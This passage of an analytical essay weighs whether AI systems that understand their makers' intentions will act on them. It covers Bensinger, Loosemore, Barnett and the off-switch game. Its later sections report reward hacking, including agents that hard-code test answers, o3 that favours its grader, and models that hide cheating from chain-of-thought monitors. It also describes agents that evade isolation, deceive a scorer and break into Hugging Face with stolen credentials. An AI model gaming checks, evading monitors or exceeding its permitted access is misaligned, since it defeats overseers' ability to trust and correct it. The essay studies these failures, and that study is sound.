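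Loosemore wanted programmers to build in a check against what they had intended. Bensinger accepts that a machine which follows the real meaning of its instructions is conceivable, but he doubts that it is easier to build than one with the right values. He argues that there may be no single method for working out what sentences mean, that interpreting a vague request requires some grasp of what the speaker values, and that a machine that understands an order still has many ways to carry it out. He says that if programmers did find code that made a machine care about their true intentions, they would have solved the problem rather than avoided it.

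The argument establishes that understanding does not guarantee obedience, which is enough to defeat Hibbard and Loosemore's charge of contradiction. It does not establish that the goal will be wrong, and Bensinger gives three separate reasons to expect that. The first is that far more people work on making machines capable than on making them safe. The second is that intelligence is useful for almost any goal and benevolence for very few. The third is that a machine slightly better than people at improving itself can build on that advantage, but a machine with partly right values has no tendency to move towards the right ones. These forecasts about research are much more open to dispute than the logical point. They also rely on the assumption that programmers fix the goal before the machine understands anything and that the machine then pursues it exactly.

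### Hume on belief and desire

The distinction between what a machine knows and what it pursues is an old one in philosophy. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argued that reason alone cannot move anyone to act. A man who believes there is bread in the cupboard will go to the cupboard only if he also wants bread. He held that no desire is in itself contrary to reason, and wrote that it would not be irrational to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger".

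In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he puts in his basket. The two lists may end up identical, but if the shopper's list doesn't match the basket, he has bought the wrong things, whereas if the detective's doesn't match, he has made a mistake in his record. Desires are like the shopper's list, and beliefs are like the detective's. The machine in Bensinger's story has beliefs about what its makers intended, but even perfectly accurate beliefs would not make it act on those intentions.

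Some philosophers reject Hume's view and hold that sincerely believing an act is right gives a person some motive to do it. They can still accept Bensinger's point, because the belief in his story is only about what certain people wanted. A burglar knows that the householder wants to keep her silver, and he mainly uses this knowledge to choose a time when she is out. Whether a sufficiently intelligent being would come to have better goals is a separate question, and Bostrom's answer, the orthogonality thesis, is no.

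MIRI's own example, in its 2017 research agenda, is that people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not then give up contraception. Natural selection has no intentions, as the agenda acknowledges, but people do understand the process that made them without adopting its apparent aim.

### Goals stated in English

When Bensinger was writing, people usually pictured a machine's goal as a formula that programmers would type in. People now give language models their goals in English, and the models usually do what was meant. Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that this removes one of the difficulties MIRI had described. His evidence was GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that year.

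Barnett separates three achievements that the debate tends to run together:

- A machine may *understand* human values, in the sense that its model of the world includes them.
- Its makers may have *specified* those values, which means that they have a function they can consult to learn how good or bad any outcome is.
- The machine may *care* about the values, so that it acts to bring about what the function rates highly.

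Understanding human values is different from specifying them, because a machine that understood them might lie about them or stay silent. Barnett agrees that MIRI never expected machines to lack understanding, but argues that it expected specifying values to be hard, as well as getting machines to care about them. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky describes someone who wants to save their mother from a burning building but asks only for her to be further from its centre. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called the scene "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI, and blamed the flood first on everything that Mickey's goal had left out.

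Barnett argues that GPT-4 had gone most of the way to solving this part of the problem. When asked whether an outcome is good, it gives roughly the answer an ordinary person would, in words anyone can read. He thinks developers could soon consult a successor as an adequate "human value function", but he does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. He also points out that the genie in Bensinger's title pursues the goal its makers gave it too faithfully, without caring what they intended by it. The title is commonly misread as saying that the genie ignores that goal.

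MIRI's main reply was that the hard part had always been making a machine care about what humans value. Soares recalled earlier writers saying that a machine could of course read Wikipedia, watch some people and work out what humans value, and that "the hard bit is in making it care". Barnett's quotations make it hard to believe that MIRI thought this was the only hard part. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected systems to become as good with language as GPT-3 and GPT-4 so early, and that this had changed some of their views. In 2010 Yudkowsky had approved of a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. If that were true, by the time a machine could take instructions in English, it would be too late to use its understanding to make it safe.

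A different reply concerns how good the function has to be. A judge that is right about nearly every plan it meets in conversation may still be wrong about a few, and a powerful planner can find them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge mistakenly approves one harmful plan in 10,000 and that its mistakes are independent of each other. The probability that at least one of *n* harmful plans gets through is

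1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*

This is about 0.1% for ten plans and over 99% for 50,000. A planner that picks the plan the judge rates highest is therefore likely to pick one of the judge's mistakes, provided the judge rates some of those mistakes very highly. Barnett answers that this sets a higher standard than Yudkowsky's essay did, since the essay seemed to locate the missing information in an ordinary person's judgements. He also quotes Yudkowsky as later saying that he would count it as success if a machine merely refrained from killing everyone. Barnett's answer is fair as history, but it does not help an engineer whose planner is searching for the judge's weak points.

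A year later, Barnett regretted his careless wording and restated his main idea. He wrote that around 2015, people who worried about AI commonly expected a machine to follow a subtly mistaken goal to its logical extreme, whereas language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them. The restated claim covers what the models do as well as what they can say, so evidence of how they behave under pressure is directly relevant.

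### Using a machine's knowledge to set its goals

In a 2023 debate on the risks of AI, Mitchell objected to a scenario in which a machine told to fix climate change decides to eliminate people because they are the source of emissions. She called this the fallacy of dumb superintelligence, a phrase that seems to have come from Loosemore. Seth Herd, in *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* (2023), thinks she was partly right. He agrees with Bensinger that understanding a request does not make a machine want to fulfil it, but he thinks this led researchers to wrongly treat a machine's knowledge as irrelevant to making it safe.

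Herd traces the mistake to early writers' assumption that a machine might improve so quickly and unpredictably that nobody could safely let it learn anything before it had the right goal. If so, its makers would have to specify the goal without using the machine's own understanding, as in step 3 of Bensinger's argument. But neural networks like today's improve at a fairly predictable pace, at least until they begin to direct their own learning. Developers can stop training when a network knows a good deal about what people want but is still too weak to be dangerous, then aim its goals at concepts it has already learned.

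Herd gives three examples. The first is that developers already train language models on people's ratings of their answers, and a limited number of ratings has a wide effect because they select among concepts the model already has. Herd does not consider this method promising on its own. He has more hope for the second, agents built on language models, which could receive their top-level goals in ordinary sentences and interpret them using everything the model knows. The third is a proposal by the researcher Steven Byrnes for machines with a separate *critic*, a component that scores how good each thought or plan is. Developers would get the machine to think about human flourishing, record which parts of its network became active and adjust the critic to score that activity highly.

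This answers Bensinger's claim that developers cannot use the machine's understanding. They can use an earlier version's understanding, though not the finished machine's. Herd thinks this would produce only a loose match with human values in familiar situations, and he leaves open whether the match would survive further learning or new circumstances. Aiming the network is also difficult because developers do it with examples and scores. In most examples, what the user wanted is also what the scoring program rewarded, so a network could learn to pursue either.

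### A coding agent that rigs its tests

Suppose a developer who runs an online shop asks a coding agent to repair the function that calculates postage. The developer has written ten tests, each of which checks the function's price for a parcel of a given weight and destination. "Get the tests passing," the developer writes. After several failed attempts, the agent writes a function that recognises those ten parcels, returns their expected prices, and charges nothing for any other parcel. All ten tests pass, as the developer asked, but the developer meant that the function should give the right price for every parcel.

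This is *reward hacking*, in which an agent scores well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. It has at least three possible explanations.

- *Misreading*: the agent thought that the developer wanted nothing more than ten passing tests.
- *Indifference*: the agent knew that the developer wanted a working function, but it was pursuing a passing score.
- *Habit*: earlier training had rewarded moves of this kind, and the agent made one when it got stuck. It had no settled goal that the move served.

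The result on the screen is identical in all three cases, so the developer has to do something further and watch how the agent responds to tell them apart.

| | If told the intention | If asked afterwards | If retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading | It stops | It defends the function as what the developer asked for | Clearer examples cure it, on new tasks as well |
| Indifference | It carries on, unless the new instruction changes what will score | It states the intention correctly, or lies if lying helps its score | Penalties make it better at avoiding detection |
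| Habit | It sometimes stops, depending on the wording, the timing and how stuck it is | It readily admits the fault, and may repeat it the next day | It improves in situations like those in training and continues elsewhere |

The predictions overlap in places. When asked afterwards, an indifferent agent with no reason to lie would give the same answer as an agent acting from habit, and a model's account of why it did something may be unreliable. More than one explanation can also be true, since training that rewards a habit often enough may eventually produce something like a goal. Misreading is easier to distinguish from habit and indifference than those two are from each other.

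### Scoring well without any idea of the task

The best-known early case involved an agent that had no concept of what anyone intended. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an agent on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to drive in circles in one spot, hitting the same few targets as they reappeared, and it never finished the race. It took in images of the game and produced steering commands, and training strengthened whatever movements brought points. It had received no instructions and had no concept of a race, so it could not have misread the task or chosen to disregard it.

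*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), a survey published by MIRI, starts from cases like this one. It also cites a 2018 study by John Zech and colleagues of networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The networks had learned, in part, to recognise which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia than others, and they did much worse on unfamiliar scans. This case resembles Yudkowsky's doubtful story about the tanks, but it is documented.

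Habits of this kind also form in systems that do understand language. In 2026, several versions of ChatGPT began habitually mentioning goblins and gremlins. According to Rogero, OpenAI explained that a reward designed to produce a "nerdy" personality happened to score answers higher if they mentioned such creatures. The models learned to mention them, and OpenAI then used some of that text to train further models. The models clearly hadn't misunderstood a request for goblins, and there is little reason to think that they had goblins as a goal.

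Such cases make it risky to infer a motive from a high score. The boat did not understand racing, but that tells us little about systems that can explain the rules of racing and write about how to break them.

### When people tell the agent what they want

In June 2025 METR published results that test the misreading explanation fairly directly. It gave a model the same task with different instructions added and counted how often the model reward hacked. Rogero reproduces the figures.

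| Added instruction | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help research on Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

If the model had misunderstood what METR wanted, these instructions should have reduced the rate to nearly zero. The instruction that stated the designer's intention most plainly had the highest rate. The differences between the rows may not mean much, because all the figures are multiples of 5%, which would fit as few as 20 runs for each instruction. If there were 20, then 70% and 80% differ by only two runs. But even the lowest figure is much too high for a misunderstanding to explain.

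Later models have behaved similarly in some tests. In February and March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of a coding test, according to METR figures that Rogero cites. METR also found that models sometimes ignored an instruction not to cheat while referring to it in their chain of thought, so they had not overlooked it.

In the misconfigured security tests, however, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped in every rerun that included an explicit prohibition from the operator. This does not contradict the "do not cheat" result, because the prohibition was more specific and the model came from a different generation. Together, the two results fit habit better than a fixed indifference to instructions, though an indifferent agent might also stop if it took the prohibition as a sign that continuing would earn nothing.

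A subtler kind of misreading may also remain. Kunvar Thaman, whose benchmark Rogero describes, found that in 72% of reward-hacking episodes the model wrote out a rationale, and he suggests that models often present an exploit to themselves as legitimate problem-solving. An agent that does this understands the request but talks itself into a convenient reading of it, much as Mythos 5 did with the evidence about its surroundings. Thaman also found that models that behaved properly on standard tasks could begin to cheat on harder versions. A simple misreading would not explain this, because making a task harder does not change what the request means.

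#### GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating is now common enough to make some measurements of ability unusable. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same set-up. It counted as cheating any attempt to improve the score by exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task disallowed. OpenAI also acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its documentation, quoted by R&D World.

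METR wanted to estimate the model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
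| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although both come from the same runs. They differ because one scores the model on the stated goal and the other on the intended meaning. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measure of what the model can do. It judged from other evidence that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. It also noted that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

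The cheating often required skill, including finding out how a test worked and what the expected answer was, and an agent does not acquire that skill by misunderstanding what a test is. This weighs against the objection, which a critic in Pinker's tradition might raise, that an agent which cheats this much is just bad at the tasks, though METR's standard method does count the attempts as failures.

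Transluce, an organisation that studies AI behaviour, examined transcripts of users' real coding sessions rather than laboratory tests. Rogero reports that it looked for agents that weakened the checks on their work or lied about having succeeded, and that it classed the behaviour as severe in nearly 2% of sessions. This small share supports Barnett's claim that models *usually* do what users mean, but across millions of sessions it would still amount to many severe cases.

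### Asking and retraining

Questioning an agent afterwards should reveal whether it misread the request, because an agent that had would defend its actions. Opus 4.7 instead admitted, under specific questioning, that it had no permission for its attack. An agent acting from either indifference or habit would be expected to admit the same, so the admission doesn't show which of the two explains the attack.

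An experiment by Axel Højmark and colleagues, a collaboration between OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, comes closer to doing so. According to Rogero, they trained OpenAI's o3 model further to give it particular beliefs about what users, developers and the grading program each preferred, then observed which preference it followed when these conflicted. The model strongly favoured the grader's preference, and increasingly so as its training progressed. A mere habit would not adjust to new beliefs about what the grader likes. In the published evidence, this is the closest case to Bensinger's genie, which knows what people want and pursues something else, though here the goal came from training and nobody wrote it down.

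The results of retraining are more mixed. Using another model to monitor the chain of thought helps developers detect cheating. But Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that if the monitor's verdict becomes part of the reward, models can learn to disguise their reasoning and keep cheating. The indifference explanation predicts this, but selection can produce the same result without any intention to deceive, because training removes the episodes in which the model writes openly about cheating and leaves those in which it cheats without writing about it.

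A fall in detected cheating is therefore hard to interpret. METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehavior. METR said it might worry more if future models showed much less misbehavior, because they might have learned to evade detection. The incidents OpenAI had shared with METR already included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. OpenAI had a legal right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

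Other results fit better with the view that models act from habit. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models that learned to reward hack, and found that the models also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. If a model's behaviour is a collection of learned responses, we would expect new training to change it in situations that resemble the training but not in others.

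The same researchers had more success with *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. A model that cheats with permission is following instructions, and the training then does much less to make it dishonest elsewhere. Rogero notes that nobody understands well why the method works, and that later research has found gaps in it. Still, the result counts against the view that the model does not understand its task. The cheating is the same with or without permission, so if the permission changes what the model learns, its understanding of what people want is affecting its training. Herd's proposal depends on a similar effect, but here the effect also works in reverse, because a model that knows it is breaking the rules may learn to break rules in general.

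### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

The largest body of evidence about what cheating agents know comes from July 2026, when agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of security exercises. In each exercise, an agent had to use a specified weakness in a piece of software to obtain a hidden code. The designers of ExploitGym estimate that 30 to 40% of the exercises are impossible to complete in the intended way. OpenAI published a technical report in August, alongside an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

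OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through shared software and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. While the attack was gathering pace, 533 agents were using the message board, and over 90% of them took part.

The agents had read the exercise correctly. Their instructions required them to use only the named weakness and warned that they would fail if they did anything else. Wijk and colleagues used classifiers to search between 10 and 30 transcripts for signs of what the agents thought was allowed. The agents often wrote that their conduct was not what was intended, and the investigators saw no agent conclude that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," meaning Hugging Face's infrastructure.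 Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

#### What the agents were after

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents worked out how to produce the hidden codes without completing the exercises. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scoring program would examine their transcripts and reject any code obtained this way. So they spent the following days trying to find out how this scorer worked and how to deceive it, and they broke into Hugging Face largely to look for clues. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the codes they already had.

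They therefore went to extraordinary lengths to satisfy an examiner they had imagined. They also understood the rule about the named weakness well enough to predict how someone would enforce it, but they treated it as an obstacle to passing and gave little weight to it as a statement of what OpenAI wanted.

The investigators used AI to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

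| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' attempts. Given these figures, indifference looks like a good explanation, with the agents aiming for a passing score.

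Some of the agents' other behavior is hard to explain if they were concerned only with their own scores. They shared discoveries on the message board that did nothing for their own tasks, and some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail. One decided to sacrifice its run after others urged it to, even though it had a large budget left. Many also had no clear idea of how the attack would help them and hoped to come across something useful. Wijk and colleagues mention that, according to one researcher, the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents, which may explain some of this. If so, their helpfulness was a trained habit that continued in a setting no one had planned for.

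Rogero also suggests how the models may have learned to cheat. For more than two months, OpenAI's models had been exploiting an internal system during training, to exchange messages and later to gain administrative control. OpenAI did not know until the system crashed in early July. Any success the models gained this way would have raised their scores and strengthened the behaviour.

#### Scruples that rarely changed anything

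The agents sometimes raised ethical doubts, and a few acted on them. One recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but continued to use stolen credentials. When an agent asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, a second agent objected that this would manipulate a real person, and the first dropped the idea. Ruling out a polite email during a large break-in is inconsistent with both a stable set of values and the consistent pursuit of a high score.

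None of the agents told a human what was happening. A search of all the roughly 1,300 transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered it. One decided that reporting exposed passwords was not its task, and others saw no easy way to contact anyone and did not look for one. The agents worked hard to mislead the automated scorer, but the investigators found only rare, weak signs that they were trying to hide from people. The agents knew what their makers had asked for, but they seem hardly to have thought about the makers themselves. An agent deliberately working against its makers would have had good reason to worry about them.

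The incident differs from Bensinger's genie, which has a definite goal and pursues it without wavering. The agents at Hugging Face had a strong pull towards passing, a weaker pull towards helping each other, and occasional scruples. But the incident supports the more general claim that Bensinger shares with Hume. Plain English instructions gave hundreds of agents accurate beliefs about what OpenAI wanted, and they still did something else. This also counts against the broader form of Barnett's claim, though only for agents that have impossible tasks, run for a long time and work alongside other agents.

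#### Limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of the material. The same model made up about 5% of the agents involved. They found that it made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so their account may be too charitable to the agents. They did not have time to check the classification of motives in detail. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

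Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that, according to researchers, better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. What else would help depends on why the agents behaved as they did. If they were acting from habit, removing impossible tasks and exploitable tests from training should weaken the behaviour, whereas agents with a settled interest in passing would look for new ways to pass. The correct explanation cannot be determined from the incident. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that the investigators could not question, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers no longer had access to it either. The investigation also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

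## Doubting one's own reasoning

Loosemore's second argument does not require the machine to care what its makers wanted. He claims that any machine advanced enough to be dangerous would know that its own reasoning can go wrong. He thinks this knowledge would be enough to stop it from forcing the drip on people who were begging it not to.

### The Doctrine of Logical Infallibility

Loosemore lists five facts that such a machine would know about itself:

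- Many of its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries. It may reason about infelicity, for example, without being able to point to a certain case of it.
- New information can overturn what it now believes.
- The probabilities it reasons with contain unavoidable errors.
- Its builders may still be changing its methods of reasoning, and a change can have unexpected effects, especially on long or abstract chains of thought.
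- It has limited resources, so it has to cut its searches short, and its conclusion may depend on exactly where it stopped.

He then imagines the programmers confronting the Maverick Nanny. They remind it that its reasoning can lead to conclusions that sharply contradict the evidence, and tell it that the drip is one of them. The story can continue only if the machine replies that it doesn't care. Loosemore infers that its designers must have built it to treat any conclusion it reaches as beyond question, and he calls this the *Doctrine of Logical Infallibility*. The machine may still attach a probability to a conclusion, but it cannot consider that the reasoning behind it may be faulty.

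His argument has six steps.

1. An advanced machine knows that its reasoning is fallible.
2. Before it carries out the bizarre plan, it receives overwhelming evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong.
3. It carries out the plan anyway, so it treats its conclusions as infallible.
4. Treating one's conclusions as infallible contradicts the knowledge that they are not.
5. An intelligent machine would notice this contradiction and redesign itself to remove it.
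6. So no intelligent machine would carry out the bizarre plan.

Loosemore finds the same Doctrine behind the predictions of Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher who argued in 2008 that goal-driven machines will resist being turned off and grab resources unless their designers take special precautions. Loosemore thinks only a machine that never questioned its conclusions could pursue efficiency so fanatically.

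Step 1 is hard to dispute. The five facts are textbook knowledge about AI, and today's chatbots will recite most of them on request. But a machine can learn from these general facts only that some of its conclusions are wrong, not which ones. The philosopher David Makinson described a similar situation in 1965, in his paradox of the preface. An author believes every statement in her book, yet apologises in the preface for the errors that must remain. She still publishes, because she has no particular sentence to correct. The Nanny's general knowledge that it is fallible likewise gives it no reason to drop this plan in particular. Loosemore therefore needs step 2, in which the protests are evidence that the drip itself is a mistake.

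### Error by whose standard

Whether the protests are such evidence depends on what counts as a mistake. One of Loosemore's critics mentioned software that plans radiation treatment from images of a tumour, and extending that example shows two kinds of mistake. Suppose the programmers designed the software to give the tumour a full dose and the spinal cord as little as possible. If it misreads the scan and aims a centimetre too far to the left, it makes an *error by its own criterion*. If it reads the scan perfectly but its plan destroys the salivary glands, which the programmers forgot to include, it makes an *error by the designers' intention*. That plan scores very well on the software's criterion, but the doctors wanted the patient to be able to swallow comfortably afterwards.

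Software that doubted its own reasoning could catch the misread scan by requesting another image or repeating the calculation. But repeating these checks would not reveal the problem with the glands, because the software's criterion doesn't refer to glands. A doctor who looked at the plan would notice the problem at once. Even if the doctor objected, the software would have no reason to change the plan unless its criterion gave some weight to what doctors think.

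The Nanny can be modest in the same limited way. In the earlier numerical example, it gave the drip a 0.9 probability of raising average happiness to 10, with 0 as the alternative, and it valued ordinary improvements in medicine, housing and work at 6.6. If it revises that probability to *p*, the drip is worth 10*p*, so it will abandon the plan once *p* falls below 0.66. Engineers could change its mind by showing that the pumps clog or that brains stop responding to dopamine, but saying "this is not what we meant" would work only if it gave the machine evidence about how happy people would be on the drip.

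This machine checks its conclusions for errors and revises them when the evidence changes, but it still installs the drips, so step 3 does not hold for it. It never checks the formula that scores the outcomes, and none of Loosemore's five facts implies that the formula is wrong.

Doubt about one's own success can make matters worse. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so largely because they doubted that a scoring program would accept the codes they could already produce. Because their doubt was about the score, it gave them no reason to return to what OpenAI had asked for.

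### Loosemore's critics and his answers

Loosemore posted the longer version of his essay on LessWrong, a forum where MIRI's researchers and many of their readers discuss AI. In a thread that opens with the question *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, the main reply was that Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser do not believe the Doctrine, which the commenter agreed would be completely crazy. As the commenter explained Yudkowsky's view, the machine listens to the protests, understands them and updates its beliefs, but "these conclusions don't have much to do with what I care about". This is Bensinger's argument applied to self-doubt. Another reply suggested that Loosemore had described *value infallibility*. A machine can accept that any of its factual beliefs might be wrong and still have no way of concluding that it was mistaken about its goal.

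Loosemore answered that he had coined the phrase only as a label for behaviour that MIRI's writers themselves predict, in which a machine goes ahead with a plan despite massive evidence that it conflicts with the goal that was supposed to justify it. He also reported that when he presented the paper at a workshop, Omohundro readily accepted that the Doctrine was implicit in the machines Omohundro was describing. This is Loosemore's account of the conversation, and Omohundro may have had a weaker claim in mind.

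A critic then pointed out that Loosemore was using two versions of the Doctrine. In the essay, the machine does foolish things because it regards its conclusions as sacrosanct, whereas in the discussion it realises that they are foolish but is "tragically compelled to do them anyway". Loosemore saw no substantial difference and said he had meant something close to the compelled version. But the difference matters a great deal to his argument, because a machine that regards its conclusions as sacrosanct contradicts its knowledge that it is fallible, as step 4 requires, while one that acts on a goal knowing that its makers regret it need not hold any contradictory beliefs.

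#### The gardener with a flamethrower

Loosemore illustrated the contradiction with a robot gardener whose goal is to pick strawberries. Its planning system concludes with certainty that it should use a flamethrower. The robot knows what people do with strawberries, predicts that it will deliver smears of charcoal, and hears the kitchen staff protesting. Loosemore said the robot needs no special measure of wrongness, because the plan is inconsistent with everything the robot knows about the words in its goal.

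One commenter asked, "What's logically wrong with getting strawberries off a plant by burning them?" Another replied that it depends on how the robot works. If it executes tasks as stated, the chef's distress is just another fact about the kitchen. If it tries to find out what the chef wants and provide that, the distress is evidence that it has chosen the wrong plan. The second commenter thought that a robot would take the chef's wishes into account only if somebody designed it to, and that doing this well would be difficult.

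The flamethrower is an awkward example because burning the fruit is a poor way to pick strawberries on almost any reading. A robot that chose it would probably be making an error by its own criterion, and Loosemore would be right to expect it to notice. The drip is harder for him because it does maximise something. He conceded that he had come up with the strawberry example quickly but said the details of the twisted reasoning shouldn't matter. They do, because they determine whether the robot's knowledge conflicts with its own goal or only with the chef's wishes.

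A further comment traced the misunderstanding to two different ideas of what a goal contains. Yudkowsky's defenders imagine that an order to make people happy comes with an enormous file specifying what happiness is. Loosemore imagines that the order leaves the details to be worked out through investigation or people's advice. If the file fully defines happiness, no protest can show that the machine has the wrong idea of it. If the details are open, protests are among the best evidence the machine can get, and ignoring them would be a failure by its own criterion. Loosemore's argument is therefore much stronger for machines with open goals. People's instructions to language models are open in this way, but the tendencies a model acquires in training may not be.

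### Logical machines and swarm relaxation

Loosemore thinks his opponents overlook open goals because they have one type of machine in mind, which he calls *Canonical Logical AI*. It stores knowledge as symbols that each stand for something identifiable, combines them into statements with degrees of truth, and derives further statements by fixed rules. Its goal system holds statements such as "maximise human happiness", breaks them into subgoals and scores possible states of the world. If the programmers write one goal statement badly, no other part of the machine can outweigh it.

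His alternative is *swarm relaxation*. The machine consists of many small units, most of which need not stand for anything identifiable. Weak constraints between the units make some combinations fit better than others, and the units keep adjusting until they settle into a state that satisfies as many constraints as possible, though no single constraint has to hold. People seem to read bad handwriting this way. The same smudged shape looks like an H in "THE" and an A in "CAT" because the neighbouring letters make a different reading fit better in each word. Loosemore proposes that goals work this way too, with the goal of making people happy connected to thousands of facts about consent, harm and ordinary life. He says that human beings, about seven billion of them, are already swarm relaxation intelligences.

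In the LessWrong thread, a critic objected that people with such minds have sincerely favoured forced sterilisation and even human extinction, so a machine that weighed constraints as people do might reach the same conclusions. Loosemore answered that thousands of constraints would have to fail independently and at the same time. This would be a very good answer if the constraints were independent. If 100 independent constraints each had a 10% chance of pointing the wrong way, the probability that at least half would do so together would be less than 1 in 10^20. But one mistaken assumption can make many constraints point the wrong way at once, as Claude Mythos 5's assumption that it was in a simulation did.

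Language models resemble swarm relaxation more than Canonical Logical AI. They store knowledge across a vast number of connections, they have no separate list of goal statements, and every word in their context can influence the next one. Unlike swarm relaxation, a typical language model computes each token in one pass through its layers and cannot go back to change tokens it has already produced. It can write that it was wrong and change course, but its earlier text stays in the context and continues to influence what follows.

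This may explain why language models sometimes behave as if they held the Doctrine, although nobody built it into them. The models that Laban and colleagues tested kept building on their early guesses, and Mythos 5's stated doubts shrank as it worked. Loosemore predicted that swarm-like motivation would be stable because it took so much context into account. Language models also take in a lot of context, and a plain statement from outside usually corrected Mythos 5, but its context also included its own earlier reasoning, which worked against correction.

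### Whether the machine would redesign itself

Loosemore ends his argument by predicting that even the worst-designed machine would make itself safe. If someone built a logical machine with the Doctrine inside it, he argues, the machine would discover the contradiction and turn itself into a swarm relaxation system. It would also put the code that checks its plans against its makers' intentions in the most secure place it could find.

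A Nanny that was overconfident in its factual conclusions would have a reason to fix that fault, because overconfidence would lead it to choose plans that failed and so produced less happiness by its own measure. The fix would give it better-calibrated beliefs but leave its measure of happiness unchanged. It would have no reason to add a check that blocked the dopamine drip, because the check would lower its expected score. For Loosemore's argument to work, the machine must also revise its final goal, and knowing that it is fallible does not by itself give it a motive to do so.

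In the thread, a critic asked Loosemore what he meant by calling the design incoherent, since people hold contradictory beliefs and can still be dangerous. He gave three answers:

- The contradiction is in the component that controls everything else, where a logical system can least afford one.
- A superintelligence that knew about so damaging a fault would do something about it.
- If the machine violates the meaning of its goal when the goal is happiness, it ought to do the same with its other goals and fail at nearly everything.

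The first two answers assume that the machine has contradictory beliefs, which a machine with a fixed measure of happiness need not have. The third doesn't need that assumption, because it restates Loosemore's earlier claim that a mind's errors are connected. He imagines a machine with such errors taking the baby out to the compost heap when it meant to answer a move in postal chess. He accepts that certain planning systems would behave as the doomsday stories describe, but says they would be too incompetent to threaten anyone. But the radiotherapy software may be competent enough to hit every tumour it aims at and still damage the glands every time.

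Loosemore also asked why a machine that found a conflict between its plan and the meaning of its goal could not enter a safe mode and call for help. Engineers can build that, but they must decide what counts as a conflict and who answers the call. One critic, who built systems for clients who barely understood what they needed, said that knowing he was fallible helped only when somebody else could tell him the right answer. Otherwise he would think a plan was best, remember that he might be wrong, and still think it was best.

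### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell worked out when a machine's doubts give it a reason to let someone else decide. In their model, a robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to produce value for the person. It is uncertain how much value the action has, but the person knows.

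Suppose that the action is worth +10 to the person with a probability of 0.8 and −20 with a probability of 0.2. Switching off is worth 0. The robot compares its three options:

- Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the person permits the action only when it is good.

Deferring wins because the person removes the bad outcome and keeps the good one. In general, if *U* is the unknown value of the action and the person never errs, the robot gains

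E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

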